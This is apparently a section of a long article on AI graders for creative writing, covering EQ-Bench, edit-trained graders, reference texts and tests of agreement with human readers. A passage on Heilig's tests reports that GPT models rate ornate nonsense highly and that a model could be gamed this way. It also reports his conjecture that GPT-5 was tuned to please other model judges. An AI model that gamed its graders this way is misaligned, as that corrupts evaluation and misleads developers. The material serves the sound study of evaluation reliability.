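For each criterion, the judge names a winner and marks the size of the win with one to five plus signs. EQ-Bench turns these results into ratings with Glicko, which is related to the Elo system used in chess. Elo predicts wins with the same formula as Bradley-Terry in different units, and Glicko adds an estimate of how uncertain each rating is. EQ-Bench also gives more weight to wins by a wide margin. Like reward scores, these ratings have no natural zero, so EQ-Bench fixes DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and the much smaller Ministral 3B at 200 and scales the other ratings to fit.

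The last two criteria are meant to correct LLM judges' known tendency to overrate ornate prose. They should count against the lighthouse story's tide that had forgotten the name of its shore, but they may not count enough. In one set of verdicts published by Surge AI, a data-labelling company, text A won the other seven criteria by three to five plus signs each, 28 in total. Text B won only the two criteria about ornate prose, by three plus signs altogether. The judge marked text A as overwritten but still chose it easily, whereas several human judges had unanimously preferred text B.

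EQ-Bench corrects for length by cutting every text at 4,000 characters, or about 700 words. This stops a model from gaining by writing more, but a 1,000-word story loses its ending, so the judge can't tell whether the ending follows from the rest. *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a paper about tension in machine-written stories, concludes that the tension-related criteria in EQ-Bench's rubric aren't enough to separate great stories from ones that merely have good prose.

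EQ-Bench's documentation lists biases that the benchmark does not correct. The judge may prefer its own outputs or phrases typical of language models, may lean towards cheerful or dark stories, and severely marks down erotic content. The leaderboard does report repetition, overused phrases and the share of words with three or more syllables separately, so readers can check whether a highly rated model has these habits.

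Published descriptions disagree about which model is the judge. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while *Spoiler Alert* and the running instructions in the Japanese guide list Claude Sonnet 4 as the standard judge. Claude Sonnet 4 is very probably the current judge and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an earlier one. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) ran it with few changes on newly trained models, but *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, used GPT-5.4 for the rubric scores. Scores from different judges aren't directly comparable, even when they are reported under the same benchmark's name.

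*POLARIS* also tested how much the choice of judge matters. Three LLM judges scored the work of ten models with two rubrics. One rubric, from EQ-Bench's separate test of long fiction, gave only the names of twelve qualities. The other included anchors, which describe what particular scores mean. For example, a 3 for plot might mean that the ending contradicts the opening. The judges' agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.64 with the bare names and 0.81 with the anchors. The two rubrics differed in other ways too, so the anchors may not explain all of the improvement, but they take little effort to add.

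Rubric scores tend to bunch at the top because a judge can give two good stories the same high mark. Asking the judge to pick the better story forces it to separate them. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page describes another story benchmark that originally had a panel of LLM judges score stories from 0 to 10 and has also moved to pairwise comparisons.

Direct comparisons can be unreliable too. In the *POLARIS* tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a much higher rubric score than GPT-5.4-mini (83.0 against 74.9), yet preferred Opus in only 9% of direct comparisons. Its choices depended heavily on which text came first. To correct for this bias, Fein and colleagues showed their untrained judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Comparisons also take more computation in training. Scoring 16 stories takes 16 gradings, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the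 judge sees both orders.

A prompted judge is still a very cheap way to rank finished models. A full EQ-Bench evaluation costs about $10 per model and needs no training data. However, the developer is relying on the judge's existing taste, which may not match the user's own, according to the documentation.

### Editors' corrections

Two Reddit stories can differ in plot, characters, style and jokes, and the vote totals don't show which difference mattered. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) avoids much of this problem by training on edits. Its data come from LAMP, an earlier collection in which expert writers improved 1,282 paragraphs written by language models. Each record contains the writing instruction, the original and edited paragraphs, and a quality score from 1 to 10 for each paragraph.

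Suppose a model writes a paragraph about a lighthouse keeper that includes a line about a forgetful tide. An editor replaces that line with "He still set out two cups" and changes nothing else. The edited paragraph becomes the preferred text in a pair, and the original becomes the rejected one. The grader can only learn from the sentence that changed, because the rest is identical. Real edits involve about eight changes per passage, but the two versions still have far more in common than two separate stories do.

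Chakrabarty and colleagues used each of the 1,000 training records in two ways. They showed the grader both paragraphs, in both orders, and trained it to pick the edited one. They also showed it each paragraph alone and trained it to predict the score. Their best grader, trained on both tasks, used ModernBERT-Large, a small model that classifies text instead of generating it. It beat similarly trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

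They tested graders on 4,729 comparisons from five collections. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the best edit-trained grader, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, GPT-4o and Pangram, the AI detector from the prize disputes.

| Collection | What the grader compares | Edit-trained | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | machine and human texts | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
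| Art or Artifice | long stories by machines and people | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| LAMP test set | machine paragraphs and edited versions | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | prize-winning authors and student imitators | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | machine texts, with votes from the public | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

The ten-point lead over o3 overstates the edit-trained grader's advantage. On Synthetic Mirror, a grader can get every answer right by identifying the machine-written text, as Pangram's perfect score shows. Without that collection, the edit-trained grader averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. The remaining lead comes from LAMP, whose test set is from the same project as the training data. On the other three collections, o3 is level or ahead. The edits therefore taught the grader to recognise the faults of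 machine prose and to tell when an editor had fixed them, which is useful for improving a writer model. But they gave it no visible advantage over o3 in choosing between two good human texts.

Written explanations also improved the grader in this experiment, whereas in *LitBench* they made graders of Reddit stories worse. Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write explanations for the training pairs, following examples from two professional writers who quoted the passages they were discussing. A Llama grader trained only to choose between paragraphs averaged 57.6%. When it was trained to write an explanation along with its choice, it averaged 67.3%. When it was given the explanations to read in training but didn't have to write any, it averaged 70.2%. The two projects used different data and models, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but explanations modelled on professional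 writers' comments may have been better to learn from.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used their grader for best-of-n selection. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. A second model, trained on the same experts' edits, produced 20 edited versions of each draft by marking weak phrases and rewriting them. The grader scored all 20, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers, recruited through leading American creative writing programmes, then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. Three writers ranked each set. At $100 for every ten sets, the 300 rankings cost about $3,000.

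The top-scoring edits had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the first drafts. Editing alone helped only a little, even though the random edits had also scored at least as well as the drafts. Most of the improvement came from using the grader to choose. This is good evidence that the grader's scores agree to some extent with professionals' judgments, but only for choosing among 20 versions of one draft, which is a much weaker form of selection than training a writer model on the scores.

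Writers were also more likely to agree with the grader when the two scores were further apart. Overall, the writers preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time, and this rose to 72.2% when the scores differed by more than 1 point. An individual writer agreed with the grader only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was above 3 points. A developer could therefore act only on large differences in score, since small ones are close to guesses.

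The LAMP paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long, so the grader doesn't learn to judge whether a plot is coherent. Its training data also lacked excellent human prose, so Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five prize-winning authors and 80 by creative writing students who had published in literary magazines. They gave every paragraph by a prize-winner a 10 and every student paragraph a 7.5. With short prompts, the retrained grader gave prize-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models medians of 4.8 to 6.6. The models may well be that much worse, but the gap is partly a result of the added scores, which were based on the writers' reputations and not on a judgment of each paragraph.

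### A reference text

Developers can also give the judge a good answer to the same prompt. An early EQ-Bench judging prompt, described on the *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* page, combined 36 narrow criteria with an exemplar response. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such an answer helps.

Developers rarely have a professional answer to a prompt, so Feng and colleagues collected professional fiction, essays, reports and contracts in Chinese and English, then derived instructions that each text would satisfy. The resulting 1,258 tasks were of four kinds: filling a gap in a text, expanding an outline, revising a draft, and writing a whole text from a short instruction. GPT-5.2 was the judge, and it received the professional text as a reference, along with a rubric and a list of traits.

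To test the judge, 36 annotators with writing backgrounds rated texts by nine language models for 200 of the tasks. The researchers then paired the texts and checked whether the judge and the annotators rated the same one higher. They repeated the test after removing each part of the judge's prompt. The table gives the percentage of matches.

| What the judge received | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing a whole text |
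|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| No traits | 78 | 82 | 78 | 76 |
| No rubric | 76 | 78 | 74 | 72 |
| No reference | 72 | 64 | 64 | 56 |

Removing the reference lowered agreement the most on every task. On whole texts, agreement fell from 92% to 56%, or from 0.84 to 0.12 when corrected for chance. Every figure in the table is an even number, which suggests that there were only 50 pairs per task. With so few pairs, 56% can't be distinguished from guessing, but a 36-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

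The 56% is still surprisingly low, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 73% on Reddit stories without a reference. Perhaps a prompt designed around a reference works badly without one. GPT-5.2 also scored each text separately, and without a reference it may have given both texts in many pairs the same score. The reference helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but other judges may lose less without one.

A reference probably helps because, unlike a general rubric, it shows the judge what a good answer to this particular prompt looks like. But it may also lead the judge to reward answers for resembling the reference. If the reference is a restrained story about a widowed keeper, a very funny story about a keeper who hates the sea could lose marks just for being different. The expert raters in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues valued stories that differed from others on the same subject, so this could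 be a serious fault in a grader of fiction, though it matters less for a contract.

Some reference texts are written by language models. Feng and colleagues compared their professional texts with answers from three language models and replaced the human text whenever a model's answer won, which happened in 10.5% of cases. The replacements may be better, but they also add some machine style to the references.

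### Combining the choices

A developer can combine these designs, for instance by giving a rubric to a trained grader or a reference to a prompted judge.

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Score each text | Takes one grading per text and gives training a number to use directly | Good texts bunch together at the top |
| Compare two texts | Separates texts of similar quality | Needs many more gradings, and the order of the texts can sway the verdict |
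| Use a rubric | Makes the standard visible and easy to change | Leaves out any quality that its writers didn't list |
| Use no rubric | Lets a trained grader pick up qualities that nobody has put into words | Hides the reasons for a score |
| Use a reference | Raised agreement on whole texts from 56% to 92% in the test by Feng and colleagues | Needs a good text for every prompt and may penalise originality |
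| Use no reference | Works for any prompt | Leaves the judge to guess what a good answer looks like |
| Train the grader | Beat the best untrained judge by 78% to 73% on Reddit stories | Needs thousands of examples and copies the taste of the people behind them |
| Prompt a general model | Needs no training data and costs about $10 to rank a model on EQ-Bench | Relies on the judge's existing taste |

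## Checking an AI grader against readers

A developer can check whether a grader judges writing as readers do by having both judge the same texts and measuring how often they agree. Results of published tests range from no agreement on how surprising a story is to close agreement on student essays. Much of the difference comes from which texts the researchers chose and what they asked about them.

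### Setting up the test

The test needs texts that played no part in building the grader. A trained grader can do well on its own training pairs by memorising them, so the developer holds some pairs back. A prompted judge needs held-out texts too, because developers adjust its prompt. Suppose a developer tries twenty prompts on the same 100 pairs of stories, and each prompt would agree with readers 60% of the time in the long run. The best of the twenty could easily reach 67% by luck, and the developer would need a fresh set of pairs to find this out.

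Neither the readers nor the grader should know who wrote a text. Removing names and labels stops people from marking a story down just because it is labelled as machine-written. Readers may still recognise a machine's story, as the experts in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues usually did.

Several readers should judge each text, because the grader's result means little until we know how often readers agree with one another. If two experts choose the same story in 75% of pairs, a grader that agrees with each of them 74% of the time is about as good as another expert. If the experts agree in 95% of pairs, a grader that agrees with them 74% of the time is poor.

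The grader should also judge each text more than once. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the same judge gave consistent verdicts on the same item across three runs only 40% of the time. They also asked a judge both whether solutions to practical problems were conventional and whether they were unconventional, and it contradicted itself on about 20% of the solutions.

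Finally, the developer should split the results by genre and by type of author. Suppose half the test pairs set a human story against a machine story, and experts prefer the human one in 90% of those. A program that recognises machine prose and always picks the other story will match the experts on 90% of the mixed pairs and, by guessing, on 50% of the rest, which makes 70% overall. It would look like a fairly good judge of fiction, but it would be useless in training, where the grader has to compare one machine story with another.

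### A test on two hundred stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) ran a test of this kind in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* and reported the results separately for human and machine authors. They used 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that also supplied *LitBench*, and 100 machine stories. Five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) each wrote 20 of the machine stories, from other prompts on the forum.

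A group of 115 people, ranging from professors to readers with no academic background, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions. They gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. The AI judge, Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rated each dimension in a fresh session so that a high mark for fluency couldn't influence its mark for originality. The table gives the average ratings.

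| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
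| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers gave the two sets similar ratings. They rated the model stories higher on elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity (the sense of a personal voice). No other difference was statistically significant, but with samples this small the test could easily miss a true difference of a third of a point.

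Llama rated the model stories higher on all eleven dimensions, and on six of them it gave every model story a 5. The scores on those six would be useless for training, because stories with equal scores all get an advantage of zero.

The prompt may have caused some of this bunching. Readers used a scale from poor to excellent, while Llama's instructions defined a 5 as clear, strong evidence of the quality being graded. A competent story might show clear evidence of originality without being excellent. The prompt also left out each story's premise, even though "usefulness" measures whether the story answers it. But these faults applied equally to both sets of stories, so they don't explain why Llama scored the machine-written ones higher.

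Llama's scores for the human stories varied more, so Tutone and colleagues checked whether Llama and the readers ranked those stories in a similar order. They used a version of Kendall's rank correlation that adjusts for ties. Without ties, this correlation is the share of story pairs that Llama and the readers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no ties, 0.31 would mean that Llama and the readers ordered about 66% of pairs the same way, and 0.01 would mean about 50%, which is what guessing would produce.

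Elaboration was the highest of the eleven dimensions, perhaps because length and detail are easy to detect. It also seems to have influenced Llama's creativity scores, which correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and not at all with its surprise scores. The dimensions that correlated most strongly with readers' creativity ratings included novelty, originality, surprise and value. Llama also tended to give lower originality scores to stories whose wording it found harder to predict.

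Even a good grader would get fairly low correlations on this test, because an average of about two ratings is a noisy measure of what readers think. If two readers' ratings of the same story had a correlation of 0.3, a grader that perfectly predicted the average rating across all readers would reach only about 0.5 on Kendall's measure. Compared with that maximum, 0.31 for elaboration is respectable. The result for surprise is still very poor, unless the readers themselves hardly agreed about what was surprising.

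It's harder to know how far these results apply to other judges and stories. Llama 3.3 is older than all five models that wrote the stories. Tutone and colleagues chose it partly because they had limited computing resources, and they acknowledge that other judges may be more or less biased. The human stories came from an amateur forum, so the readers' ratings don't show that models write as well as professionals.

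Translation may also be one reason why the two sets of stories seemed so similar. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian was reading machine prose in both cases.

At least one AI judge has shown the opposite preference. Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models. The human plots averaged 2.69 out of 5 and the machine plots 2.02. They then counted a plot as creative only if Claude gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Three human plots and no machine plots passed, for an accuracy of 51%, which they describe as close to random guessing. But the accuracy is low mostly because the cut-off is strict. Judging by the average scores and their spread, Claude would rate the human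 plot higher in roughly three-quarters of random pairs.

Even so, that would show only that Claude can tell human plots from machine plots. Lu and colleagues labelled all the human plots creative and all the machine plots uncreative, instead of having readers judge each one. As a check, annotators compared 30 pairs and agreed with the labels 73% of the time.

### Professional writers and EQ-Bench

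EQ-Bench's judge is a more important case, because its scores feed a public ranking of models. The main evidence against it comes from Surge AI, which runs a rival ranking. For Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other professionals compared pairs of texts over 5,000 times without knowing which models had written them. The tasks included writing bedtime stories, business documents and emails to landlords, and harder ones such as imitating the Beat poets of the 1950s. The writers scored each text as a whole and on eight qualities, and explained their choices.

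Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's scores agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The phrase "as little as" suggests that 43% was the lowest of several results, and Surge AI gives neither the others nor the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 200 comparisons, a grader choosing at random could easily score that low. The figure is good evidence that the grader did badly on some set of texts, but it doesn't establish how badly it does in general.

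Surge AI's main example is a request for a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2 Instruct, then second in EQ-Bench's ranking, wrote about a young woman who leaves home, falls in with her roommate and discovers beer. In the opening lines she compares time to "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". Gemini 3 Flash wrote a drier story about a student whose mother packs towels in the car and gives unwanted advice: "The towels were monogrammed. The advice was not."

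The human judges unanimously preferred Gemini's story, but EQ-Bench's grader gave Kimi's the lopsided win described earlier. One judge counted four metaphors in Kimi's first five sentences and called the effect "excessive to the point of parody". The same judge objected that the prompt asked for a story about the transition itself, but Kimi's continues for years after college, until the narrator has a law degree and an ex-wife.

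Some of the grader's marks are defensible. Kimi's story has scenes, dialogue and a romance, while Gemini's is mostly a string of witty remarks, so a reader could reasonably prefer Kimi's characters and atmosphere. The marks for coherence and for following the prompt are much harder to defend, because the human judge's objections on those points are specific and easy to check.

In a second example, a woman wants a text message telling her partner that she is leaving him and that the children will stay with him. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro wrote a long letter with headings such as "Reasons Why", and mistakenly promised him plenty of time with the children. GPT-5.2 Chat wrote four short paragraphs and got the arrangement right. The expert preferred the short message, but EQ-Bench's grader preferred the letter, praising its clear organisation and richer picture of the relationship.

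That comparison is a little unfair to EQ-Bench, because its criteria are for fiction, and some, such as "world and atmosphere", don't suit a break-up text. But it shows why results should be split by genre, since a judge that works tolerably on stories may reward the wrong things in a message.

Surge AI sells human evaluation and training data, so it benefits commercially if these findings lead developers to distrust automatic graders. Its *DAYJOB* page, for instance, advertises its work for Anthropic, which included recruiting researchers and organising expert review. Surge AI also chose which of thousands of examples to publish. Paech, who created EQ-Bench, doesn't appear to have replied to the criticism.

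Paech does test judges, though by a different standard. In an early version of EQ-Bench's Judgemark, each candidate judge scored writing by 19 models. The benchmark measured how closely the results matched EQ-Bench's own scores and the public's votes on LM Arena, and how biased each judge was towards its own work and that of related models. These checks are sensible, but none of them compares the judge with an expert reader.

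The two rankings disagree about Kimi K2 Instruct. By August 2026 it ranked 33rd of 35 on Hemingway-bench, where Gemini 3 Flash ranked ninth. Human judging also has limits. Thousands of expert comparisons separated good models from weak ones but could not reliably order the leading models, because the margins of error for second and ninth place overlap.

### Student essays and original phrases

AI graders have done much better on short essays. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses GPT-4.1 to score an essay against a rubric and suggest changes. To check the scores, the researchers hired two English tutors from a university language centre to rate 96 short argumentative essays about whether college students should have part-time jobs and whether restaurants should ban smoking. The tutors used the same rubric as GPT-4.1, which covered content, organisation,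 vocabulary and language use. They didn't know which feedback tool the person revising each essay had used.

Bai and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. The kappa between the tutors and GPT-4.1 was 0.88 for the total score, and it fell to 0.76 when GPT-4.1 scored the essays without the rubric. The tutors agreed with each other almost perfectly on the 24 essays that both rated, at 0.96 on a similar scale.

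The 0.88 may overstate the agreement. The essays came from an experiment in which 48 students each revised four essays, two with AI help and two without. GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted revisions an average of 16 to 31 points out of 100 higher than the originals, depending on the tool. Part of the agreement could therefore come from telling heavily improved essays from lightly improved ones. On a separate set of 640 essays by learners of English, kappa between GPT-4.1 and expert raters was 0.68, which is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

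Agreement also depended on what GPT-4.1 was scoring. For the 96 essays, kappa was highest for language use (0.73), followed by vocabulary (0.66), organisation (0.58) and content (0.53). The order was the same for the 640 essays. Even a kappa of 0.53 is moderate agreement.

Another encouraging result concerns single phrases in fiction. Some researchers measure a text's creativity by how many of its n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) are missing from a huge collection of existing text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this measure with 26 professional writers. The writers read passages of about 400 words, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half written by language models. They judged whether each of 2,783 expressions made sense alone, whether it fitted its context and whether it was original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

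Rare wording was a poor guide to creativity. The writers judged that about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not creative, including GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Tutone and colleagues found a similar result for whole stories, where a measure built on n-gram novelty had a correlation of only 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings.

Language models did better than word counts. Saakyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 some examples and asked it to find the phrases the writers had marked as original. They scored it with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the right phrases and flags few wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 41 out of 100, while picking phrases at random scored 10. On phrases that didn't fit their context, GPT-5 scored 13.5 and random picking scored 2.

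These scores look low, but the writers didn't agree closely with one another either, so no judge could have matched them all. Their reported kappas were 0.78 for originality and 0.72 for fit, on a version of kappa that assumes people would agree half the time by chance. But the writers marked only 7% of expressions as original and 8% as ill-fitting. Two people marking expressions at random at those rates would score about 0.74 and 0.71, because both would leave most expressions unmarked.

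Saakyan and colleagues then tried GPT-5 on a new set of passages imitating famous authors. Three expert writers had compared imitations by writing graduates with imitations by language models. The experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more original phrases, adjusted for length. The odds ratio was 1.88, so a one-unit increase in the difference between two passages would raise an even chance of being preferred to about 65%. GPT-5's counts of ill-fitting phrases didn't predict the experts' choices, although they did help to predict the general public's choices on a different set of texts.

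Some of this success may again come from differences between human and machine prose. The writers in the main study found human prose more creative, so a count of original phrases might predict the experts' choices largely because it tracks which passage a person wrote. The n-gram measure also predicted those choices nearly as well (an odds ratio of 1.66), even though it performed poorly on individual phrases.

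An explicit standard probably made the essays easier to grade. The tutors and GPT-4.1 used the same rubric, and the tutors agreed about how to apply it. The essays were also short and had an ordinary purpose, and good grammar and clear organisation are a large part of what a teacher wants from such writing. By contrast, a story can surprise one reader and not another, and whether it does depends on everything that came before.

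Short texts aren't always easier, however. GPT-5 had to read only a few hundred words to find phrases that didn't fit, but it usually missed the ones that the writers had marked. A grader may therefore also miss lines like the one about the forgetful tide in the lighthouse story.

### What an agreement figure allows

A grader's agreement with the readers in a test justifies using it in place of those readers, on texts like the ones they read. The best *LitBench* graders matched 78% of Reddit votes, so a developer can use them to guess which story Reddit users will like. With the right rubric, GPT-4.1 can help score short student essays. We can't infer from either result whether a literary editor would enjoy a novel that one of these graders rated highly.

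A grader can make many mistakes and still rank models correctly if its mistakes don't favour one of them. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of stories and prefer the new model's story in 60, and the grader agrees with the experts on 70 of the pairs. If its mistakes are random, it will pick the new model about 54 times (70% of 60 plus 30% of 40), so the new model still wins, but by a smaller margin. Detecting a 54% preference takes about 1,220 comparisons, compared with 194 for a 60% preference, which is practical when a machine makes them.

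Now suppose that all 30 mistakes fall on pairs where the experts preferred the new model. The grader will pick the new model only 30 times and rank the old one far ahead, even though it still agrees with the experts 70% of the time. Running more comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. If EQ-Bench's grader made mistakes of this kind in favour of ornate prose, that could explain Kimi K2 Instruct's positions on the two rankings. Developers should report which models a grader overrates as well as how often it agrees with readers.

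High agreement can also come from easy pairs, such as a good story and an incoherent one. Training mostly involves closer pairs, and on those even the edit-trained grader built by Chakrabarty and colleagues matched individual writers little more often than chance. A developer who plans to train a model on a grader's scores should test the grader on groups of stories from that model. The developer should also repeat the test during training, because after a few hundred steps the model may no longer write the kind of story used in the first test.

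## Finding what a grader overrates

An agreement figure shows how often a grader is wrong. A developer also needs to know what the grader overrates, because training will produce more of it. One way to find out is to change only one feature of a text and have the grader score both versions. If a story's score rises when someone pads it with empty phrases, the grader overrates length.

Comparing two versions of the same story shows what a grader overrates much more clearly than comparing stories by different authors. If one version merely takes twice as many words, only the extra words can explain a consistent difference in score. With different authors, the longer story may also be the better one. Before Fein and colleagues balanced the *LitBench* pairs for length, Reddit readers had usually chosen the longer story, and many of those stories were probably better, since a writer with a good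 idea has more to say. A grader that favours long stories could therefore be right about most of those pairs.

Readers should judge both versions too, because a change that the developer meant to be harmless may improve the text or spoil it. With both sets of scores on the same scale, the calculation is:

overrating = change in the grader's score − change in the readers' score

Suppose padding raises the grader's average score by 0.4 and lowers the readers' average by 0.6. The grader then overrates padding by 1 point. If the readers' average had also risen by 0.4, the grader would have been right to reward the extra words.

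A developer can remove a text's headings or swap the author's name without changing a sentence. Style is harder to change on its own, because rewording a sentence usually changes its meaning. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, concludes that style and meaning can't be cleanly separated, since longer runs of words are tied to a text's content. Changing "He missed her" to "Her absence filled the lamp room" adds an image, but it also adds a claim about the room. A test of style therefore depends more on the readers' scores than a test of headings does.

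### Nonsense in a literary style

The best-known test of this kind comes from Christoph Heilig, who leads a research group on early Christian stories at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich (LMU, *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones*, 2025). He began with three flat sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then rewrote them in increasingly far-fetched ways and asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10 (The Star, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*).

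The rewrites used separate groups of words, including references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The most extreme versions made almost no sense. One began, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, which was new when he described the results in March 2026. The models consistently rated nonsense higher, even when they reasoned before answering.

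Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The nonsense raised some ratings and lowered others. Phrases that have nothing to do with the reasoning could therefore sway graders of essays or reports, as well as graders of fiction.

It's less clear that the models mistook nonsense for sense. A person asked about literary quality might also give the dull original a low mark, and might give the nonsense a few points as an attempt at experimental poetry. A stricter test would scramble a good ornate passage, so that both versions had the same vocabulary but only one had a meaning. GPT-5 would probably do badly on it, given how many ill-fitting phrases it missed in the test by Saakyan and colleagues.

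Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at Cambridge who took no part in the research, told AFP that such phrases can short-circuit a model's judgement, but that he wasn't sure people are very different. Giving the same versions to human readers would help settle this. He also pointed out that someone who knows the trick can exploit a language model that works with little human oversight, as when an academic journal uses one to review submissions.

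Publishing a test can also spoil it. Heilig described a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed GPT models calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the chatbot to recognise them, but the later models may instead have learned the phrases from training data that included his article. Either way, a model that recognises the test phrases may still overrate new ones.

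The 2025 work began with GPT-5's fiction, in which Heilig found metaphors that sounded literary but made no sense. Saakyan and colleagues found a similar one in a GPT-5 passage, about a whisper that embarrassed the chairs. Heilig conjectured that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent. We would expect high ratings from other models if he were right, but also if GPT-5 and those models had learned the same preferences from similar training data, so we can't infer from the ratings how OpenAI trained GPT-5. Heilig told AFP that the fault could pass from one generation of models to the next as companies use models to judge each other's work, and that he had seen this in his tests.

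### Length, formatting and ornament

Length is one of the easiest things for a model to measure, and graders can learn to overrate it. Fein and colleagues trained a grader on pairs that weren't balanced for length, and it overrated length. The baseline that Jia and colleagues used for *Writing-Zero* also produced longer outputs as training went on.

An altered-text test gives the grader both versions in full, whereas EQ-Bench cuts text off at 4,000 characters. The developer can also run the test in reverse by having an editor cut a wordy story by a third without losing anything. A good grader should score the shorter version higher.

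The evidence on formatting is thinner. The break-up letter that EQ-Bench's grader preferred had headings, but it was also much longer than the message it beat, so the headings may have had little effect on the grader's choice. A developer could test this by adding headings to the short message and changing nothing else. Headings may improve a business report, so the developer would need to test each kind of writing separately.

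Heilig's tests suggest most directly that graders overrate ornament. EQ-Bench's grader also gave an easy win to an overwritten story by Kimi K2 Instruct. Graders could have learned this preference from people, since the lay raters in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues also rewarded varied vocabulary.

A little ornament often helps a passage, unlike padding. A developer can therefore add metaphors to a plain passage one at a time and have both readers and the grader score each version. Readers' ratings might rise for the first two metaphors, level off at the third and then fall. If the grader's score is still rising at the eighth, the grader overrates metaphor, and the developer can see roughly where its scores start to diverge from the readers' ratings.

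### Text that resembles the grader's own

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour text like its own output. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) lists favouritism towards a judge's own model family among the known biases of LLM judges, along with biases related to a text's length and its position in a pair.

A judge needn't recognise its own work for this to happen. A proposal from 2024, when researchers were studying judges such as GPT-4, is that graders favour text they find predictable. A language model gives a probability to every token it reads, just as it does when it writes. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly it predicts a text:

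perplexity = e^(average of −log(probability of each token))

If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it generates tokens to which it assigns high probability. Related models assign similar probabilities, so text from one has low perplexity for the others too. A judge that scores predictable text as better written will therefore favour text from its own family, even if it isn't told which model wrote what.

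If judges favour text because they recognise it as their own, they should give no bonus to equally predictable text by a person or an unrelated model, but if they favour predictability, they should reward it whoever the author is. The results from Tutone and colleagues fit the second explanation better. Llama gave near-perfect scores to stories by models from five other companies. It also tended to give stories lower marks for originality when it found their wording harder to predict, even though originality usually makes a text less predictable.

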